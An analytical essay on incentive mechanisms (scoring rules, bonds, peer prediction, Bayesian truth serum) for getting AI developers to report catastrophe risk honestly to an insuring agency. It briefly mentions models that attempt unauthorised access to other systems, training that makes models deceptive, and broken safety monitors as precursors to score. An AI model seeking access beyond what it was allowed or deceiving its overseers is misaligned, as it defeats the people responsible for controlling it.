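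The bias reverses when people judge forecasters only after disasters. Then b is zero and the best report is 100%. Lerch and colleagues simulated one forecaster with the best available information and another whose forecasts were always far too high. Over all cases, the first had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the second 6.96. Among the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the second had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. As a real example, Lerch and colleagues cite the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, after which an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. A higher court acquitted them in 2015. An employee who expects an inquiry after any disaster may therefore overstate the risk, while their employer has reason to understate it.

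Whom the zero result applies to depends on the size of the disaster. A $100 billion loss could bankrupt a developer, but the government could still pay outside experts, so a proper scoring rule would work for them. A catastrophe that destroyed the government or killed the experts would prevent those payments, and the rule would fail for the experts too.

### Bonds and payment in advance

Requiring the developer to post a bond ensures that the agency can collect a penalty even if a catastrophe bankrupts the firm, but it doesn't give the owners a financial reason to report honestly. The developer deposits money before the period starts, and the agency deducts any penalty at the end. After a catastrophe, whatever remains of the deposit goes to the firm's victims and creditors, so the owners don't care how large the penalty was. They care about the refund after a year without a catastrophe, which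 is largest if they reported zero risk.

For honesty to pay, some money that depends on the report has to reach the owners before any catastrophe could happen. Suppose the agency pays the developer K(r − r²/2) immediately, and takes back Kr at the end of the year if there has been no catastrophe. The developer expects to gain

K(r − r²/2) − (1 − p)Kr = K(pr − r²/2)

which is largest when r = p. A deposit of fixed size can guarantee the repayment. If K is $100 million, a developer that believes the risk is 1% and reports 1% receives $995,000 and will probably have to return $1 million. Its expected gain is $5,000, compared with $950 if it reports 0.1%, and nothing if it reports either zero or 2%.

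This scheme works only if the owners value money today just as much when a catastrophe is coming, which is plausible if they can spend it in time. The agency must also know the developer's cost of borrowing. Without interest, the advance payment is a free loan, and a developer that puts the risk at 1% and discounts next year's money by 5% would report about 6%. This is a serious weakness when the probabilities are around 1%, because even an interest rate one percentage point too low would nearly double the report.

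For a disaster that the government would survive, the agency could score individual employees instead of the firm, since their savings wouldn't disappear with it. This would work only if the employees trusted the government to pay them afterward and owned so few shares in the firm that lowering its premium wouldn't matter to them.

### Precursors and near misses

Smaller incidents are more common than catastrophes, and developers can survive them. An agency could score forecasts of precursors, such as a model's unauthorised attempts to gain access to other systems, and of near misses, which could have become disasters but did not. In the earlier estimate for Model X, a 10% chance of an unauthorised attempt was the first of three steps to a $100 billion loss. If a perfect quadratic score is worth $1 million, a developer that reports 5% instead of 10% for that step loses $2,500 on average.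 If the agency scores only the 0.01% probability of the $100 billion loss, a developer that reports half that figure loses a quarter of a cent on average.

Precursors therefore solve much of the problem of rarity, and they avoid ruin entirely. But they help only if the small events lead to the large one by a path whose remaining steps somebody can estimate. Karger and colleagues say that forecasts of such indicators help only if the indicators are actual precursors, and the simplest sets of indicators come from informed observers' hunches about what goes with a long-term risk. In the example, scoring would give the agency good evidence about the first two steps, but the agency would still have to guess the probability of the last and most uncertain step, from a missed attempt to a $100 billion loss.

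The outcomes also have to be hard for the developer to influence. A developer often learns of a near miss by searching its own records, as Anthropic did when it found a January break-in months later. A developer that had forecast few incidents could protect its score by searching less thoroughly or by classifying an incident as minor. It could also train a model to avoid the behaviour the agency counts, which would improve its record without necessarily making a catastrophe less likely. Scoring on near misses would therefore need outside investigators with access to the logs, and the agency might then learn as much from the logs as from the forecasts.

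### Mixing questions that resolve with questions that don't

An agency could ask developers about many things at once, including next month's test results and the chance of a catastrophe. It would score the answers it could check and use the scores to decide how far to trust the rest.

Lehmann explains that honesty remains the best strategy if the organiser scores only a random selection of the reports, because each report then has some chance of counting. For example, researchers could ask which of ten studies would hold up if repeated, and repeat just one. But the forecaster must not know which answer will count, and the choice must not depend on the outcomes. A developer knows that the agency can check a test result next month and probably can never check a catastrophe forecast, so scoring its forecasts of test results gives it no direct reason to be honest about catastrophe.

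We can then only infer that honesty and skill on frequent small events carry over to rare large ones, which is doubtful for honesty. A developer gains little by lying about a test result that everyone will soon see, but might gain hundreds of millions by lying about catastrophe risk. A strategic developer could even be honest about test results to make its lie about catastrophe risk more believable. Forecasting tournaments provide little evidence on whether honesty carries over, because participants don't pay premiums based on their answers.

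There is some evidence on whether skill at short-term forecasting carries over to long-term questions, and it is mostly discouraging. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of existential risks. An agency therefore couldn't have used the accuracy scores to choose between high and low estimates. The result doesn't prove that skill fails to carry over, since nobody knows which long-term estimates are right.

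An excellent general forecasting record also helped little on AI. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI systems actually made on four benchmarks, while experts in the field gave it 24.6%. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Most individuals also failed to beat a simple formula that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who always dismissed such risks would have built a good record for the same reason.

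Philip Tetlock's research identified the superforecasters, but *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), his defense of forecasting tournaments against their critics, concedes that it is unclear how much the training and other methods behind superforecasting can improve estimates of rare, high-impact events. Karger and colleagues note that a century of research has shown that training is hard to transfer, even between subjects that differ only superficially. They propose practice in simulated worlds, where people can forecast events with probabilities below 1% and see the results. Simulations can supply as many catastrophes as forecasters need, but the practice will be useful only if the designers understand how real ones happen.

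Full Accuracy Scoring compares resolved forecasts with outcomes, and unresolved ones with other people's forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues tried it in 2023 on data from two past tournaments and found that it predicted people's eventual accuracy better than their record so far did. Lehmann points out that the part based on other people's forecasts worked extremely well in one tournament and barely at all in the other, and that the difference is unexplained. Both tests were possible only because the questions eventually resolved.

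## Peer prediction, or scoring one report against another

A proper scoring rule needs an event that either happens or doesn't, and peer prediction uses another respondent's report as that event. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser named the method and gave it its standard form in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). They had in mind product reviews and grant panels, where nobody ever learns the true quality, but the same reasoning could apply to developers that have each tested for the same danger.

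### How one report predicts another

Evidence with a common cause is correlated, so one respondent's evidence helps to predict another's. Miller and colleagues show why the simplest way to use this link, paying people for agreeing, fails. In their example, half of all products are good and satisfy 85% of buyers, and the rest satisfy 45%. A dissatisfied buyer should still give the next buyer a 54% chance of being satisfied, and so would expect to earn more by claiming to be satisfied. Rare warnings make the problem worse. In the earlier example of a warning sign, a developer that saw the sign gave its rival only a 15% chance of seeing it, so paying for agreement would encourage that developer to keep quiet.

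The 2005 method instead rewards the forecast that a report implies:

1. The organiser works out in advance how common each kind of evidence is and how strongly one respondent's evidence predicts another's.
2. Each respondent reports only their own evidence, such as "warning" or "no warning".
3. The organiser converts that report into a forecast of what a peer will report.
4. The organiser scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, using the peer's actual report as the outcome.

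In the product example, a complaint implies a 54% chance that the next buyer will be satisfied, and praise implies 71%. The dissatisfied buyer believes the chance is 54%, so complaining leads the organiser to enter the forecast the buyer would want.

Honest reporting is an equilibrium because, if the peer is honest, the peer's report is an ordinary uncertain event, and a strictly proper rule gives the highest expected score to the forecast the respondent actually believes. Only an honest report produces that forecast, as long as different evidence always implies different forecasts. Miller and colleagues call this condition stochastic relevance and prove that in their setting it fails only by coincidence.

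Economists had already used correlation in this way. In papers from 1985 and 1988, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean studied sellers whose buyers have private but related valuations. One buyer's valuation helps predict the others', so a seller can add a side bet on the other buyers' reports, designed so that a buyer who lies expects to lose the bet. Miller and colleagues credit this work with the central insight, which they applied to reviews using proper scoring rules.

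### A worked example

*Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example with two kinds of evidence, which we can read as having seen a warning sign or not. Each respondent has a prior chance of 2/3 of seeing one. A respondent who has seen a warning sign puts the chance that a peer has also seen one at 80%, while a respondent who hasn't puts it at 40%.

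Let r be the chance of a peer's warning that a report implies, and let x be 1 if the peer reports a warning and 0 if not. The score is

1 − 2(r − x)²

which is Brier's quadratic rule with the penalty doubled. A report of "warning" sets r at 0.8, and a report of "no warning" sets it at 0.4.

| Respondent's report | Score if peer reports a warning | Score if peer reports none | Expected score if warned | Expected score if unwarned |
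|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.92 | −0.28 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| No warning | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

The expected scores are averages of the two possible scores:

Warned and honest: 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × (−0.28) = 0.68

Warned but hiding it: 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.36

Unwarned and honest: 0.4 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.52

Unwarned but claiming a warning: 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.6 × (−0.28) = 0.20

Lying lowers the expected score by 0.32 in either case. This is twice the square of the gap between the two implied forecasts, 2(0.8 − 0.4)², so the penalty for lying depends on how strongly the respondents' evidence is correlated. In the earlier example, a developer puts its rival's chance of seeing the sign at 15.2% if it has seen the sign itself, and 10.2% if it hasn't. Lying then lowers the expected score by only about 0.005. At $1 million a point, that is about $5,000, compared with $320,000 in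 the example from Han and colleagues.

The organiser can multiply every score by the same positive number without changing which report is best for a respondent. Miller and colleagues suggest scaling scores up to outweigh the effort of gathering evidence or an outside stake in the answer. With at least three respondents, the organiser can also make each one pay another's score, so the payments add up to zero.

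However, the organiser has to know the 0.8 and the 0.4. A review site can estimate such figures from past ratings. A government might estimate them for warning signs from tests of earlier models, but it has no record of past AI catastrophes. Under the quadratic rule, a respondent does best by choosing whichever answer implies a forecast closer to their own. The midpoint between the two figures is 0.6, so a warned developer that gives its peer only a 55% chance of being warned does best by reporting no warning. The Bayesian truth serum doesn't need these figures because it asks respondents for their forecasts directly.

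### Detailed evidence and only two answers

Real tests usually produce more than a yes or a no. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) analyses what happens when people have detailed evidence but can give only a few answers.

In their main example, the organiser pays respondents for agreeing with a peer. Each respondent sees a number that is the sum of a shared part and individual noise, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The organiser asks people to answer "high" if their number is above 0.1 and "low" otherwise. Someone who sees 0.11 should answer "high". But a number above the average is partly noise, so this person thinks a peer has only about a 48% chance of being above 0.1, and does better by answering "low". Once people just above the threshold do this, the effective threshold rises to perhaps 0.13, then to 0.16, until everyone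 answers "low". Only a threshold of exactly zero is an equilibrium, and the slightest deviation from it starts the same drift.

An agency would presumably want "warning" to mean an unusually bad test result, so it would set the threshold well above the average. If people were paid for agreeing with each other, their reports would then drift towards nobody reporting a warning.

Frongillo and colleagues found that more sophisticated schemes, including a variant of the truth serum, can have stable thresholds. But often there is only one stable threshold, and it depends on how the evidence is distributed, so the organiser can't choose what "warning" means. They recover some of that choice by asking for finer answers, such as low, medium and high, and then converting them into two categories.

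They did not analyse the 2005 method, for which Miller and colleagues had already solved a simple case. If a model is either dangerous or safe, and higher test scores always point more strongly to danger, the organiser can divide the scores into any number of ranges so that reporting the correct range is the best strategy. Miller and colleagues left open whether this is possible with more than two underlying states.

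### Respondents who care about more than the average

So far, respondents have been assumed to care only about their average payment. In the worked example, a warned respondent who reports honestly has a one-in-five chance of losing 0.28, while one who hides the warning always receives at least 0.28. A sufficiently cautious employee would hide it, even though doing so lowers the average payment by 0.32.

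Miller and colleagues suggest paying in lottery tickets, so that the score determines the chance of winning a fixed prize. Scores in the example run from −0.28 to 0.92, so a score of S can be converted to a winning chance of (S + 0.28)/1.2. A warned respondent then has an 80% chance of winning if they answer honestly and a 53% chance if they hide the warning. An unwarned respondent has a 67% chance if they answer honestly and a 40% chance if they falsely report a warning. Since the only outcomes are winning and not winning, anyone who wants the prize should prefer the higher chance.

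*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) proves that this conversion keeps honesty optimal for everyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, however they value money. Without it, a scheme that rewards honesty on average can still give some people a reason to lie. Under one existing method, for example, the rarest answer earns the largest payment when a peer agrees, so a person who gains only from a top score does best by always giving that answer.

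The lottery makes payment depend more on luck and less on careful work. Zhang and colleagues reduce this effect by dividing the questions into groups, holding a separate lottery for each group and averaging the results. For yes-or-no questions, they also designed a method called enforced agreement, which fixes in advance how many answers of each kind will count and randomly flips any surplus, so nobody gains by giving the common answer too often. Both improvements need many similar, independent questions, which an agency asking about a few kinds of disaster wouldn't have. A single lottery would still help a cautious employee, but it would not remove a developer's interest in a lower premium.

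### Evidence that only one firm has

The main limit of the 2005 method is that it doesn't penalize lying when a developer's secret doesn't change what it expects its peers to report. Both answers then imply the same forecast, so the formula for the expected loss from lying gives zero.

Suppose a developer discovers that its safety filter has been off for months. Filters fail at 10% of developers, and the failures are unrelated. Either report, "failed" or "working", implies a 10% chance that a peer will report a failure, so both earn the same score. Multiplying the scores by a larger number doesn't help, because the difference between them is zero. Even the smallest outside incentive to lie would then be enough to make the developer do so.

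The method can also reward reports based on evidence unrelated to the risk, as long as peers share that evidence. Frongillo and colleagues mention graders who could base their marks on the first word of an essay. Developers might likewise all respond to the same alarming news story.

This is a serious problem for Trout's scheme, because a main reason to ask developers is to learn what only they know. The method is better suited to dangers with a common cause. If similar training makes several companies' models deceptive, one company's warning sign helps predict another's. A stolen model or a broken monitor at one company may matter just as much to the premium, but it reveals little about other companies.

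Miller and colleagues discuss a related problem that arises when a respondent has extra information about how a peer will answer. An economist on a grant panel might have a good idea of what the computer scientists will think of a proposal and adjust their own report to match. An engineer who hears that a rival's tests found nothing could have the same reason to hide a warning. Miller and colleagues suggest asking about each kind of evidence separately, but this works only if a peer has independent evidence of the same kind.

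An agency could look for such a peer inside the company. Two employees who both know about the broken filter have strongly correlated evidence, so each one's report would predict the other's. But their employer can tell them both what to say.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) adapted peer prediction to questions that nobody can resolve. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two separate groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Anyone who expects the other group to be accurate should predict its median by working out the most accurate answer they can.

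This depends on the other group doing the work. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine three people who must estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and who win a prize only if they all agree. They could answer zero without effort, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. Agreement on any of these numbers is an equilibrium. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the modelling, and expects anyone who does it to reach the same answer, agreement on 500 million is the only equilibrium.

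In June 2021 the researchers tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid-19 cases, oil prices and temperatures. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. In the first group, prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes. In the second, they went to those closest to a panel of superforecasters, and in the third, to people drawn at random. A separate group of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions.

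The table gives median errors in standard deviations, relative to the average error of the people with random prizes. More negative numbers mean greater accuracy.

| Condition | People | Error of central forecasts | Error of full range of forecasts | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes for matching real outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
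| Random prizes | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

For central forecasts, reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring against outcomes, with no statistically significant difference. On the full range of forecasts, which also included estimates of unusually high and low results, it did slightly worse, and the difference was statistically significant. Both kinds of scoring did better than awarding prizes at random.

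This is good evidence that people will work to predict a capable panel, but it is weaker evidence about a catastrophe survey, because the questions were about public facts and nobody had a premium to reduce. The 17 superforecasters, who were apparently the panel, also competed for a prize based on the real outcomes. An agency couldn't reward its panel for accuracy about a catastrophe that may never happen.

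A second study, in the summer of 2020, came closer to those conditions. Two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid-19, and each team's forecasts served as the standard for the other's. Their rankings of the policies agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83. But the forecasters' median estimate for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and nearly 317,000 people had died by late September. Skilled people can agree on the effects of policies while badly underestimating the disaster. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports had differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average.

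Reciprocal scoring handles private evidence even worse than the 2005 method. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who finds a useful article in an uncommon language, and who should ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. They propose using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But large teams don't help with a trade secret, because outsiders can't find it. Suppose a developer learns that one of its monitors is broken and raises its estimate of the risk from 0.01% to 0.04%, but expects a panel of outsiders to report 0.01%. It earns the most by reporting 0.01% as well, so honesty now costs it money even before we consider the premium.

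Karger and colleagues (2022) recommend reciprocal scoring for questions about existential risk. This seems reasonable for outside experts working from public evidence, but an agency would need a different method to elicit a company's private information.

### Self-resolving prediction markets

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which forecasters report one at a time, and each sees every earlier forecast. After each report, the market has a small fixed probability of closing. When it closes, the last forecast replaces the outcome, and most of the earlier forecasters earn money according to how much they improved on the forecast before theirs.

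If the previous forecast was q₀, the new one is q and the last one is r, the forecaster who reported q receives

r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

Suppose a developer sees a warning sign and raises the market's forecast from 1% to 7.5%. The developer earns about 0.088 points if the last forecast is also 7.5%, and loses about 0.047 points if the last forecast has gone back to 1%. A forecaster who repeats the previous number earns nothing.

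A developer can therefore earn money here by forecasting from private information, because later forecasters see its number and may believe it, though they may also believe a false one. Confident forecasts that agree score better than uncertain ones, so a forecaster who can influence the last report has a reason to exaggerate. For a rare disaster, they might push the forecast towards zero. Hiding the reports from the last forecaster creates a different bias, because people then move their answers towards the prior.

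Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by giving the last forecaster much more independent evidence than the person being scored. They pay the last k people a flat fee, so at least k people forecast after anyone who is scored. With enough evidence from them, one false report hardly affects the last forecast, which becomes a good substitute for the truth. They prove that honesty is then an equilibrium if forecasters share a common prior and their evidence is independent once we know whether the event will happen.

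How many people this takes depends on how informative their evidence is. Srinivasan and colleagues give an upper limit on the gap between a forecaster's own belief and the final forecast they expect. For the earlier warning sign that appears in 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, 23 further forecasters with independent tests are enough to guarantee a gap below a tenth of a percentage point, while the sign that appears in 12% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones requires about 15,000 for the same guarantee. Fewer might be enough in practice, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and their tests probably share some blind spots.

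The paper contains proofs but no experiment, and it calls for empirical tests. It also suggests that an organiser could put trusted forecasters in the last k places. A government could use its own inspectors, but they would need a lot of independent evidence about each model, and the developers' honesty would then depend on that evidence.

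## The Bayesian truth serum

The 2005 peer prediction method requires figures that no government has for AI catastrophes. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, instead uses respondents' forecasts of one another's answers.

### The two questions and the score

Respondents choose an answer from a fixed list, such as "warning" or "no warning", and forecast what share of all respondents will choose each one. Let x be the share that actually chooses an answer and y the average forecast of that share. The average is geometric, which for n forecasts means multiplying them together and taking the nth root. Everyone who chose the answer receives an information score of

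ln(x / y)

This is positive if the answer is more common than people forecast, and negative if it is less common.

Each respondent also receives a prediction score. If the actual shares are x₁, x₂ and so on, and the respondent forecast f₁, f₂ and so on, it is

x₁ ln(f₁ / x₁) + x₂ ln(f₂ / x₂) + …

A perfect forecast scores zero and any other scores less. The total score is the sum of the two parts. Totals average zero across all respondents, so the basic scheme costs the agency nothing, but some respondents end up owing money. People would refuse to take part unless the agency also paid them a flat fee or made the survey compulsory. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes making it compulsory for developers, by letting only those that answered the last survey train a large model.

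One of Prelec's examples uses coin tosses, which we can recast as warnings. A danger has a 1/2 chance of being real. If it is real, half the respondents see a warning, and otherwise nobody does. A respondent who has seen a warning knows that the danger is real and forecasts that 1/2 of respondents have seen one. A respondent who hasn't seen a warning puts the chance that the danger is real at 1/3, and so forecasts 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6.

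Suppose the danger is real and everyone is honest.

| Answer | Actual share | Average forecast | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.5 | √(1/2 × 1/6) ≈ 0.289 | +0.55 |
| No warning | 0.5 | √(1/2 × 5/6) ≈ 0.645 | −0.26 |

A warned respondent therefore loses about 0.80 points by hiding the warning. An unwarned respondent who falsely reports one risks a score of minus infinity, the logarithm of zero, because nobody else will report a warning if the danger isn't real.

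### Why the honest answer is the one others underestimate

A person's own evidence is a small sample of everyone's evidence, so someone who has seen a warning should give a higher estimate of how common warnings are than someone who hasn't. The average forecast includes forecasts from people who haven't seen a warning, so a respondent who has seen one should expect that average to be too low.

Bayes' rule makes this exact when there are very many respondents. If another respondent forecast that a share f would choose an answer, and a share x chose it, then x/f is the factor by which that respondent's probability for the true state would rise if they learned that one more person had the evidence behind the answer. The information score is the average logarithm of this factor over all the other respondents. In the warning example, an unwarned respondent who learned of one warning would go from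 1/3 to certainty, a factor of 3, while a warned respondent is already certain, so the factor is 1. The average of ln 3 and ln 1 is 0.55, as in the table.

Choosing an answer is therefore like entering a forecast of the true state on behalf of each other respondent, scored by the logarithmic rule. Only the honest answer corresponds to the forecast that someone who knew both respondents' evidence would make, and that forecast has the highest expected score because the logarithmic rule is proper. *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023) places the serum in a wider family of schemes that pay people according to how much extra information improves a forecast of their answer.

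When the danger is rare, the incentive for honesty is less dependable because nearly all the reward comes from the unlikely case in which the danger is real. In the earlier example, 1% of models are dangerous, and a warning sign appears in 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Suppose that either every developer's model shares the danger or none does, and that there are many respondents. A respondent who sees the sign then expects about +0.08 for honesty and −0.10 for hiding it, a difference worth $180,000 at $1 million a point. But there is a 92.5% chance that the sign is a false alarm, in which case honesty scores −0.06 and hiding the sign scores +0.01. If the danger is real, honesty scores +1.74 and hiding the sign scores −1.46. The agency can at least pay at once, without waiting to see whether a catastrophe follows, because the score depends only on the reports.

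### Asking experts about humanity's final century

Prelec's 2004 paper illustrated the method with a question very close to Trout's, asking experts for the probability that this is humanity's final century. Nobody can check the answers, and an expert with an alarming estimate may expect few others to share it. In the illustration, the honest estimate still has the highest expected information score, because even a rare answer scores well if it is more common than people forecast.

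The following example uses three possible answers and invented numbers. Expert opinion is either calm or alarmed, with equal probability, and nobody knows which. If it is calm, 70% of experts put the probability of extinction under 1%, 20% put it at 1–10% and 10% put it over 10%. If it is alarmed, the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. Each expert uses their own estimate as evidence of whether opinion is calm or alarmed. The table gives the information score that each expert expects from each report.

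| Expert's real estimate | Share expected to agree | Reports "under 1%" | Reports "1–10%" | Reports "over 10%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 59% | +0.03 | −0.07 | −0.27 |
| 1–10% | 26% | −0.09 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Over 10% | 25% | −0.16 | +0.07 | +0.12 |

The most worried experts expect only a quarter of the panel to agree with them and almost half to answer "under 1%". If the agency paid people for agreeing with each other, these experts would answer "under 1%" too. Under the serum, they expect to lose 0.28 points by giving that answer but only 0.05 by shading their answer down to "1–10%", so the serum deters small understatements less than large ones.

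### What the theorem assumes

In *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*, Prelec (2019) states the main theorem for an infinitely large sample. Answering both questions honestly is a strict equilibrium, meaning that anyone who alone departs from it expects a lower score. The only other strict equilibria are relabellings, in which, for instance, everyone with a warning reports "no warning" and everyone without one reports "warning". The theorem doesn't rule out uninformative equilibria that aren't strict, and it doesn't guarantee honesty if a group coordinates its answers. Trout considers the existing experiments consistent with the theory but wants more of them.

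The theorem needs far more respondents than there are leading AI developers. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, give an example with three people. They share a 70% prior that a danger is real, and each has an 80% chance of seeing a warning if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it isn't. A respondent who sees a warning expects to score −0.45 by reporting it and +0.30 by hiding it. This happens because, in a group this small, the formula compares one other person's answer with that person's own forecast. If that person has seen a warning, they will also have forecast many warnings, so warnings hardly ever look surprisingly common. With unlimited respondents, the expected scores become +0.19 for reporting the warning and −0.24 for hiding it. The number of people needed depends on the respondents' prior, which an agency running the survey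 doesn't know, so it couldn't be sure that its panel was large enough.

Trout proposes that independent experts make up the vast majority of respondents. This provides enough people and gives developers a reason to expect mostly honest answers from others. But it also means a developer's inside evidence has to predict the answers of people who have never seen similar evidence.

The Bayesian truth serum also requires respondents to share a common prior, but people who disagree about AI catastrophe would probably still disagree if they had the same evidence. *Simple bets to elicit private signals* (2021) relaxes this assumption by asking respondents about more than one item, and proves that honesty is then an equilibrium, though there may be others.

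The serum also assumes that people who give the same answer have the same view of how others will answer. Estimates of AI risk fit this assumption poorly, because people can give the same answer and mean different things. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that "doom" means extinction to some insiders and the collapse of civilisation to others. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), "10%" can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty. Precise wording would resolve the ambiguity of "doom" and help with that of "10%".

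No wording would help a developer whose evidence is entirely private. Suppose an engineer's public evidence pointed to a risk under 1%, but the engineer then found that the company's monitoring was broken and raised the estimate to over 10%. The discovery is not evidence of what other experts think, so the engineer still expects the same answers from the panel as someone in the "under 1%" row of the table. The engineer's expected score is +0.03 for reporting "under 1%" and −0.27 for the honest answer, "over 10%". At $1 million a point, honesty would cost the engineer about $300,000. The serum therefore penalises an honest report that the 2005 method only fails to reward.

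Prelec also assumes that respondents care only about their score, which isn't true of a developer whose fee depends on its estimate. Trout would either make the serum's payments much larger or ignore a developer's own report when setting its fee. Independent experts can have outside stakes too, such as a reputation tied to an estimate they have already made public.

The last premise is that respondents don't already know how the group will answer. If a poll had just shown that exactly 30% of experts would answer "over 10%", everyone would forecast 30%. The information score for that answer would be ln(0.3/0.3), or zero. Every other answer would also score zero, so lying wouldn't lower anyone's score.

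Trout's ban on polling the experts beforehand applies only to participants, so other people could still publish polls. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of experts in May and June. The median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Individuals also publish their estimates. In September, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) reported one such estimate for the next decade. Banning this kind of research would do more harm than good. An agency could instead ask narrower questions, because a poll about any AI event before 2050 reveals little about how people will rate one company's next model.

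### Versions for small groups

Witkowski and Parkes designed a version that works for three or more people if the question has only two answers. It asks the same two questions as the original. To score Ann, the agency takes Bob's forecast of the share of warnings and moves it up if Ann reports a warning or down if she doesn't. It moves the forecast by the distance from Bob's figure to 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. The agency then treats the result as a forecast of Carol's answer and scores it with the quadratic rule. It adds a quadratic score for Ann's own forecast.

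In the three-person example, if Bob is not warned, he forecasts a 34% chance that Carol is warned. The agency raises this to 68% if Ann reports a warning and lowers it to 0% if she doesn't. Under the quadratic rule, the forecast nearer to Ann's own belief always has the higher expected score. A warned Ann who knew what Bob had seen would put the chance at 66%, which is nearer to 68%. If Bob is warned, he forecasts 76%, and the agency moves this to 100% if Ann reports a warning and to 53% if she doesn't. Ann's belief would then be 79.5%, which is slightly nearer to 100%. Over both cases, a warned Ann expects a score of 0.79 if she reports honestly and 0.66 if she hides the warning.

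The total score is always between 0 and 2, so nobody owes money. But the incentive to be honest is small for rare dangers. In the example with a 1% prior, a warned respondent gains about 0.024 points by being honest, or $24,000 at $1 million a point.

This version works only with yes-or-no evidence. An agency could ask whether the risk is above 0.1%, above 1% and so on, but a developer's evidence is more detailed than any one of those answers. That brings back the problem Frongillo, Kash and Monroe identified, in which respondents' effective threshold can drift from the one the agency chose.

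Radanovic and Faltings (2013) allow more than two answers in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*. A respondent whose answer matches a peer's receives 1/f points, where f is the share of respondents the peer predicted would give that answer. A match therefore earns 10 points if the peer predicted 10% and 2 points if the peer predicted 50%. A separate score rewards accurate forecasts.

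This version works only if the people who hold a view forecast a larger share for it than anyone else does. That condition fails in the final-century example. Experts whose real estimate is 1–10% forecast that 26% of the panel will give that answer, while experts whose real estimate is over 10% forecast 27.5%. An expert in the over-10% group therefore expects to score 1.00 for an honest answer and 1.06 (27.5/26) for answering "1–10%". With enough respondents, the original serum would keep that expert honest. Any survey that divides risk into ordered bands could have this problem, because people at one end may expect the middle to be popular. Radanovic and Faltings proved that with three or more possible answers, no scheme that scores the answer and the forecast separately can guarantee honesty for every set of beliefs, so schemes of this type need some such condition.

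Schoenebeck and Yu's scheme needs three people and allows their evidence to differ systematically. An outside expert might forecast what a government inspector will report about a model, then revise the forecast after hearing from one of the developer's engineers. The engineer's payment rises with how much the revision improves the forecast. With the logarithmic scoring rule, the honest equilibrium gives the group a higher total payment than any other, except one that relabels the honest answers. The agency has to question the three in the right order and keep them apart, and they must agree on how their kinds of evidence are related. The engineer still earns nothing for revealing a secret that has no bearing on what the inspector will find.

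### Choice-matching

Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, in *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, propose a method that is easier to explain. Respondents again choose an answer and forecast everyone else's. Each one receives

λS + (1 − λ)S̄

where S is the score for their own forecast under a proper rule, S̄ is the average forecasting score of the other people who chose the same answer, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Choosing an answer means joining a team and sharing its results. If people with the same view make the same forecasts, everybody should expect their own team to forecast best.

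In the final-century example, the method gives the most worried experts an incentive to report honestly, unlike Radanovic and Faltings' version. But the incentive is small. With equal weights, the quadratic rule and $1 million a point, such an expert expects to lose about $1,600 by claiming to be in the "1–10%" group and $10,500 by claiming to be in the "under 1%" group.

Choice-matching works in finite groups. It allows people with the same view to make somewhat different forecasts, provided that their forecasts are closer to each other than to those of other groups. It still assumes a common prior. A respondent is also paid nothing unless at least one other respondent chooses each possible answer. The survey therefore needs at least two more respondents than answers, and in practice many more, because if nobody chooses a band such as "over 50%", which might happen, nobody is paid. The engineer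 with the broken monitor would still do best to choose "under 1%", because that group's forecasts match the engineer's own.

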